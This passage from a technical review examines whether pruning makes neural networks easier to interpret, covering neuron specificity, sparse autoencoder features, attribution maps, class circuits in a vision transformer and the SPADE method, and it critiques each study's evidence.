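The finetuning that usually follows pruning is another complication, because it changes a network's units even without pruning. Zhang controlled for this by finetuning a dense copy of DeiT-III with the same recipe, two passes through ImageNet. DeiT-III is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. For each class, Zhang took the 50 units in the last block with the largest estimated effect on the class score and measured how well each one separated that class from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and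 1 is perfect separation.

| Model | Accuracy | Average separation |
|---|---|---|
| Original dense model | 83.7% | 0.853 |
| Finetuned dense model | 81.6% | 0.773 |
| Wanda, 70% sparse, finetuned | 80.4% | 0.791 |
| Wanda, 90% sparse, finetuned | 61.5% | 0.774 |

Pruning to 70% made the units slightly more specific to their classes than those in the control, the finetuned dense model. Without this control, pruning would appear to make them less specific. But in a second model, DeiT-B, pruning did make units less specific, so these results don't show that pruning consistently makes single units more or less specific.

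### Learned features

Since a neuron can mix several features, counting interpretable neurons might miss a change in the features themselves. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (*How Pruning Reshapes Features*, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on language models before and after pruning. They pruned Gemma 3 1B to between 20% and 60% sparsity, and Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B to 30% or 50%. They used either Wanda or a single magnitude threshold for the whole model, and did not retrain the models after pruning.

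Each autoencoder represented one layer's activations with 64 active features per token. A feature counted as surviving if it and a feature in the pruned model's dictionary were each other's closest match and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Model and sparsity | Features surviving Wanda | Features surviving magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 30% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
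| Gemma 2, 30% | 79.4% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 50% | 71.1% | 51.1% |
| Gemma 3, 60% | 17.3% | 1.2% |

Rarely active features survived pruning more often than frequently active ones. After 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3, 76.0% of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. The pattern held in nearly all of the 17 conditions Borobia and colleagues tested. They suggest that frequent features are more vulnerable because they rely on weights shared with many other features.

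A simpler explanation may be that the dense and pruned models' autoencoders started from the same random values, and rare features match because they moved little in training. When the researchers trained two autoencoders on the same model from different starting values, only 1% to 4% of the features matched. Survival rates of 70% are therefore hard to explain unless the dense and pruned models' autoencoders shared their starting values, and the paper does describe using one seed as the reference for these comparisons. In this type of autoencoder, the reconstruction error changes a feature's direction only on tokens where the feature is active, so a rare feature may stay close to where it started. The experiments don't rule this out, and repeating the comparison with different starting values would help test it.

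The researchers also tested whether dictionaries trained on the dense Gemma models still worked after pruning. For Gemma 3, the share of variance that the dictionary failed to reconstruct rose from 1.1% to 2.4% after 50% Wanda pruning and to 7.7% after magnitude pruning. For Gemma 2, it rose from 26.7% to 37.3% after Wanda pruning and to 53.3% after magnitude pruning. They conclude that the dictionaries remain usable after Wanda pruning up to 50% sparsity.

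That conclusion needs a large qualification, because the old dictionary was reconstructing the activations of a model that barely worked. At 50% sparsity, the Wanda-pruned Gemma 3 had a perplexity of 34,020, up from 64, which means it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing at random among about 34,000 options. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an old description of a feature still fits.

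The method that preserved more features did not always preserve performance better at lower sparsity either. The paper states that Wanda consistently preserved performance better than magnitude pruning, but its perplexities for Gemma 3 contradict this at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. At 30%, perplexity was worse with Wanda (822) than with magnitude pruning (333), even though Wanda preserved more features.

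Borobia and colleagues removed features one at a time and found that the output changed by almost the same amount whether or not the feature had a close match after pruning. In dense Gemma 3, the change was 0.695 for well-matched features and 0.696 for poorly matched ones. They interpret this as evidence that whether a feature survives pruning is unrelated to its importance. But they also replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which missed 37% of the variance. If they compared the result with the untouched model, as their description suggests, reconstruction error probably caused most of the change and hid any difference between features.

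None of these tests measures whether the features became easier to understand. Zhang came closer by measuring how well the features of sparse autoencoders separated image classes. The average score was 0.687 for the original vision transformer, 0.673 for the finetuned dense model and 0.661 after 70% pruning. The autoencoders also reconstructed the pruned model's activations less well, so part of this small decline may come from the autoencoders.

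### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each pixel by its influence on one prediction. The simplest kind, Vanilla Gradients, uses the size of the class score's partial derivative with respect to each pixel. This measures how strongly the class score responds when an input pixel changes slightly, so a map concentrated on a few pixels is a form of feature sparsity for that one example.

In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), Suwal, Clifford and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 on a ten-class image task, to between 10% and 70% sparsity. In each round, they reset the surviving weights to their initial values and retrained them. They measured the concentration of a map with the Gini index,

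$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{a_{(k)}}{\sum_i a_i}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels and $a_{(k)}$ is the $k$th smallest absolute score. Four pixels with equal scores give 0, and four pixels of which only one has a nonzero score give 0.75. The index doesn't count the pixels that matter, since it can be high even if every score is nonzero.

Light pruning made the maps more concentrated, and further pruning added little. The index peaked at about 10% sparsity for Vanilla Gradients and about 20% for Integrated Gradients, which averages derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one.

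Suwal and colleagues then removed pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded how fast accuracy fell. A faster fall suggests that the map highlighted pixels the model needed. By this test, Vanilla Gradients improved most at around 20% sparsity. Integrated Gradients hardly changed up to 20% but improved most at 50% to 70%, a result the abstract leaves out.

Heavy pruning looked worse when the researchers examined concepts, which they extracted by grouping similar activation patterns from image patches. For the "parachute" class, the main concepts in the unpruned and lightly pruned models were coloured canopies against the sky. From 30% sparsity, the concepts increasingly included water and unrelated textures. At 70%, most were mixed or irrelevant, although accuracy had barely fallen, from 84.2% to 84.0%. In this part of the study, the researchers judged only one class, by eye.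 They also don't describe an unpruned control network that went through the same cycle of resetting and retraining.

In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) tested four ImageNet classifiers and measured how much of each map fell inside the outline of the object. Accuracy and map quality both improved at 15% sparsity for ResNet-18 and 25.8% for ResNet-50, but they did not improve together at any level for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. With many sparsity levels and several measures, an occasional joint improvement could be due to chance. An accurate map would also score badly if the classifier relied on something outside the object, such as the water around a boat.

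Pixel-removal tests have a different problem, which Zhang showed by also removing pixels in random order. The score in this table is the average probability of the predicted class during removal, so a lower value normally means a better map.

| Model | Pixels removed in map order | Pixels removed at random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense model | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.18 |
| Finetuned dense model | 0.210 | 0.385 | 0.18 |
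| Wanda, 70% sparse, finetuned | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.14 |
| Wanda, 90% sparse, finetuned | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.01 |

The pruned models are more fragile, and their maps are no better. The 90% sparse model's maps appear to be the best by far, but the model loses confidence almost as fast when pixels are removed in random order. Fragility could also explain some of the gains that Suwal and colleagues found, since they don't report a comparison with random order. Their method fills in removed pixels more realistically, which should reduce the problem but may not eliminate it.

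### Comparing circuits fairly

Zhang's main experiment tests whether pruning makes the circuits behind decisions smaller, using 100 ImageNet classes in DeiT-III. A class circuit is a set of nodes that can reproduce whether the model assigns an image to that class when all other nodes are mean-ablated. The model has 74,160 nodes, including the hidden units of each MLP, the activations entering and leaving each layer, and each attention head's queries, keys and values.

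The search learns a mask over the nodes, as Gao and colleagues did. Three precautions make it fairer to compare different models.

- The target is the model's own decision, including its mistakes. With the true labels as the target, a circuit for the 90% sparse model could separate its class better than the model itself did.
- A clamp limits how far normalization can amplify the remaining activations. Each normalization step divides by $\max(s_{\text{clean}}, s)$, where $s$ is the scale after ablation and $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the full model's scale for the same image. If ablation reduces the scale from 50 to 2, the circuit still divides by 50.
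- All circuits for a class have to reproduce their models equally well before their sizes are compared.

For this last step, Zhang used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which circuit and model agree and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a model assigns 10 of 100 images to a class and the circuit assigns none. They agree on 90%, but chance agreement is also 90%, so $\kappa = 0$. This correction matters most for the 90% sparse models, which rarely predict the class.

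For each class, the target is the lowest $\kappa$ among the compared models' circuits. Each of the other circuits is then reduced to the smallest size that still reaches this target by removing its lowest-ranked nodes. For example, the dense circuit for "American alligator" shrank from 16.7% to 15.8% of all nodes.

### More nodes, fewer weights

The average class circuit in the dense model contained 15.0% of all nodes. In four Wanda-pruned models, at 70% and 90% sparsity, the average circuit was larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes, and the 95% confidence intervals for these increases all excluded zero. Two of the pruned models had been finetuned on the labels and two on the dense model's predictions, so the result doesn't depend on which finetuning method was used.

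Finetuning explains part of the increase. In a separate comparison, the finetuned dense control's circuits were 0.24 points larger than the original model's, and the 70% sparse model's circuits were 0.58 points larger than the control's. Magnitude pruning to 70% sparsity had a bigger effect, making circuits 2.12 points larger than the original's.

If we count weights instead, pruning seems to make the circuits much simpler. The last column below gives the number of weights in each circuit, calculated as the circuit's share of the surviving weights times the total number that survive.

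| Model | Circuit's share of all nodes | Circuit's share of surviving weights | Circuit weights per 100 weights in the dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense model | 15.0% | 22.8% | 22.8 |
| Wanda, 70% sparse, finetuned | 15.8% | 24.2% | 7.3 |
| Wanda, 90% sparse, finetuned | 15.8% | 24.9% | 2.5 |

The circuits have about a third and a ninth as many weights, but pruning removed weights from the whole network, so any fixed set of nodes would lose about 70% or 90% of its weights on average. The circuits' share of the remaining weights rose slightly.

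Zhang counts nodes because the reader has to interpret them. Removing weights can still help the reader trace the inputs to one node. In this model, pruning to 90% sparsity reduces an MLP hidden unit's incoming weights from 768 to about 77. But 77 inputs are a lot to trace by hand, and the reader still has about 11,000 nodes to explain.

### How secure is the result?

In a check on 20 classes without the clamp, the circuits of two pruned models looked 0.18 and 2.32 points smaller than the dense ones, although neither difference was statistically clear. Dense circuits gain more from amplification, so they lose more fidelity when run without the clamp they were trained with. Zhang therefore claims the increase in size only for circuits with the clamp.

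Mean ablation may also make fragile models look complicated, because they may need larger circuits to withstand it. When Zhang ablated a random 10% of nodes, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% sparse models kept about half, and the 90% sparse models kept almost none. When Zhang instead replaced activations with those from other images, the circuits of a 70% sparse model were still 1.09 points larger than the dense ones, but a 90% sparse model showed no clear difference. The evidence that pruning enlarges circuits is therefore stronger at 70% sparsity than at 90%. Pruning did not clearly shrink circuits in any setting Zhang tested.

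The absolute circuit sizes are less informative than the differences between models, which were similar when the search penalized nodes more strongly. With the stronger penalty, the search found dense circuits with about half as many nodes at the same fidelity, so 15.0% isn't the smallest possible circuit.

### Restoring pruned weights

To test whether the circuits are real, Zhang pruned the dense model to 70% without finetuning and then restored some of the removed weights. For each class, one test restored weights between nodes of that class's dense circuit. Control tests restored weights inside other classes' circuits, between random nodes, or outside the circuit but in similar layers and with similar pruning scores. The restored weights averaged only 3.6% of the weights in the model's linear layers after Wanda pruning.

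Pruning lowered the log-probability of the right class. Summed over classes, restoring each class's own circuit reversed 93% of this drop for Wanda and 81% for magnitude pruning. None of the controls reversed more than 42%. For "American alligator", Wanda reduced accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit brought it back to 92%.

Choosing weights by their estimated importance for the class did less well, undoing at most 65% of the damage from Wanda. The circuits therefore contain information that simple importance scores don't capture. This result is better evidence for the circuits than a low loss during the search, because the search never used the pruned model. However, it validates only the dense model's circuits, since Zhang didn't run the corresponding test on circuits from pruned models.

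### More modular weights

Pruning did make the weights more modular. Zhang divided the units of each MLP into 12 groups with strong connections inside each group, then added up the share of each group's connection strength that went to other groups. The modularity gap is this sum for randomly shuffled weights minus the sum for the real ones. It rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. Finetuning without pruning left it at 0.27.

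Most of the increase at 70% came from the positions of the zeros. When the shuffled copies kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the nonzero values, the gap was 0.33.

Completely separate groups would limit which features an output can depend on, but a larger gap doesn't mean that the groups are disconnected. Although pruning divided the weights more cleanly into groups, the classes shared at least as much of the computation as in the dense model. Zhang measured this common core, the nodes that appear in at least 90% of a model's class circuits. It was 17.7% as large as an average circuit in the dense model, 18.4% at 70% sparsity and 19.7% at 90%.

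### Pruning for one example at a time

The studies discussed so far use the same pruned network for every input. *SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues, 2023) instead prunes a temporary copy of the model for each example it explains. It then discards the copy, leaving the original model unchanged.

SPADE starts with one image and creates a batch of similar ones by cropping, masking and changing the colours. It runs them through the dense network and records each layer's inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$. For each layer, it then looks for sparse weights that give nearly the same outputs:

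$$\min_{\tilde W}\; \lVert \tilde W X - Y\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to at most } m \text{ nonzero weights in } \tilde W.$$

The user then applies an ordinary interpretation method, such as an attribution map, to the pruned copy.

A neuron that responds to two features shows why this might help. Suppose $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2)$, where $x_1$ detects cat paws and $x_2$ detects car parts. For a photograph of a cat with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0$, the weight on $x_2$ contributes nothing, so SPADE can remove it. For a photograph of a car, SPADE can remove the weight on $x_1$. Each pruned copy of the neuron depends on one feature, but the original depends on both, just as the maximum of $n$ numbers depends on all of them.

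The copy also doesn't show that, for the cat photograph, raising $x_2$ would raise $y$ in the original network. SPADE can help explain which active features produced an output, but it is a poor guide to what would change that output.

To test attribution maps against a known answer, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to misclassify images containing certain emoji. They measured how reliably a map ranked the emoji's pixels above the others, with 100% for a perfect ranking and 50% for chance. SPADE raised the average score across ten attribution methods from 91.0% to 96.6%, while the sparse last layer of Wong and colleagues raised it only to 91.5%.

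The researchers had used emoji images to choose how heavily to prune each layer, so they also tested ordinary images. They added pixels to a blank image in the order given by the map and measured the dense model's confidence. A faster version of SPADE raised the average score from 44.2% to 47.2%, but lowered LIME's, which had been the highest, from 73.2% to 65.4%.

In one study, 24 volunteers each saw a synthetic image that strongly activates the unit for an unnamed class, then chose which of two regions in a misclassified photograph activated that unit. They chose correctly in 69.8% of tasks with SPADE and 56.7% without it. Part of the gain came from fewer "undecided" answers, which fell from 22.9% to 12.6%. Answers were scored against the output of another attribution method applied to the dense model, so the scores are only as reliable as that method.

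Soltani Moakhar and colleagues conjecture that SPADE works by separating the features that neurons mix, but they say this needs more evidence. SPADE's most accurate version takes about 16 minutes per image, and the fastest takes about 3 seconds when it processes images in batches.

### Why sparse training might give a different result

Gao and colleagues found circuits with about 16 times fewer edges in models trained to be sparse, while Zhang found no reduction in nodes after pruning. The two studies differ in several ways, and no experiment has yet shown which difference explains their results.

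The results differ partly because the studies count different things. Measured by number of weights, the pruned vision models also have much smaller circuits. But the replication with simple stories found fewer nodes too on its pronoun tasks, so the difference in counting can't be the whole explanation. Its main circuits didn't have Zhang's clamp, however, so the node counts in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

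The level of sparsity could matter too. An MLP unit in the 90% sparse vision transformer has about 77 inputs, while a typical neuron in the sparsest language models, at about 99.9% sparsity, has only a handful. Zhang's circuits didn't shrink between 70% and 90%, but that is weak evidence about what happens at 99.9%. Testing that level by pruning would be difficult, since the finetuned model had already lost 20 percentage points of accuracy at 90%.

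Zhang hypothesises that a model that is sparse from early in training can organise its computation around the few connections it has, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that developed without that limit. Zhang cites work in which training for modular weights also produced smaller class circuits. This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it for weight sparsity.

Retraining alone doesn't seem to make pruned networks easier to interpret. Frankle and Bau reset the weights to their values from near the start of training, so the pruned networks could learn new features, yet the number of interpretable units did not rise. But their networks had to keep the pattern of zeros chosen by dense training, whereas Gao and colleagues let the pattern change during training. Frankle and Bau also measured single units, which might stay the same even if circuits became smaller.

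Training from scratch may not be necessary either. Yan and colleagues obtained smaller circuits by rewriting the weights of dense language models as products of sparse factors. Zhang points out that this method creates new intermediate units, while pruning keeps the old ones. If the old units mix many features, removing some of their connections may not separate those features.

Gao and colleagues also limit the number of active units in their models, which pruning does not do. Korznikov and colleagues found that such a limit helps even with dense weights, so it could account for some of the benefit attributed to sparse weights. No one has tested whether limiting active units would also shrink a pruned model's circuits.

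Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch. To separate the explanations, the experiment would also need to include versions with and without sparse activations, match the pruned models' levels of weight sparsity, and count both nodes and edges under the same clamp.
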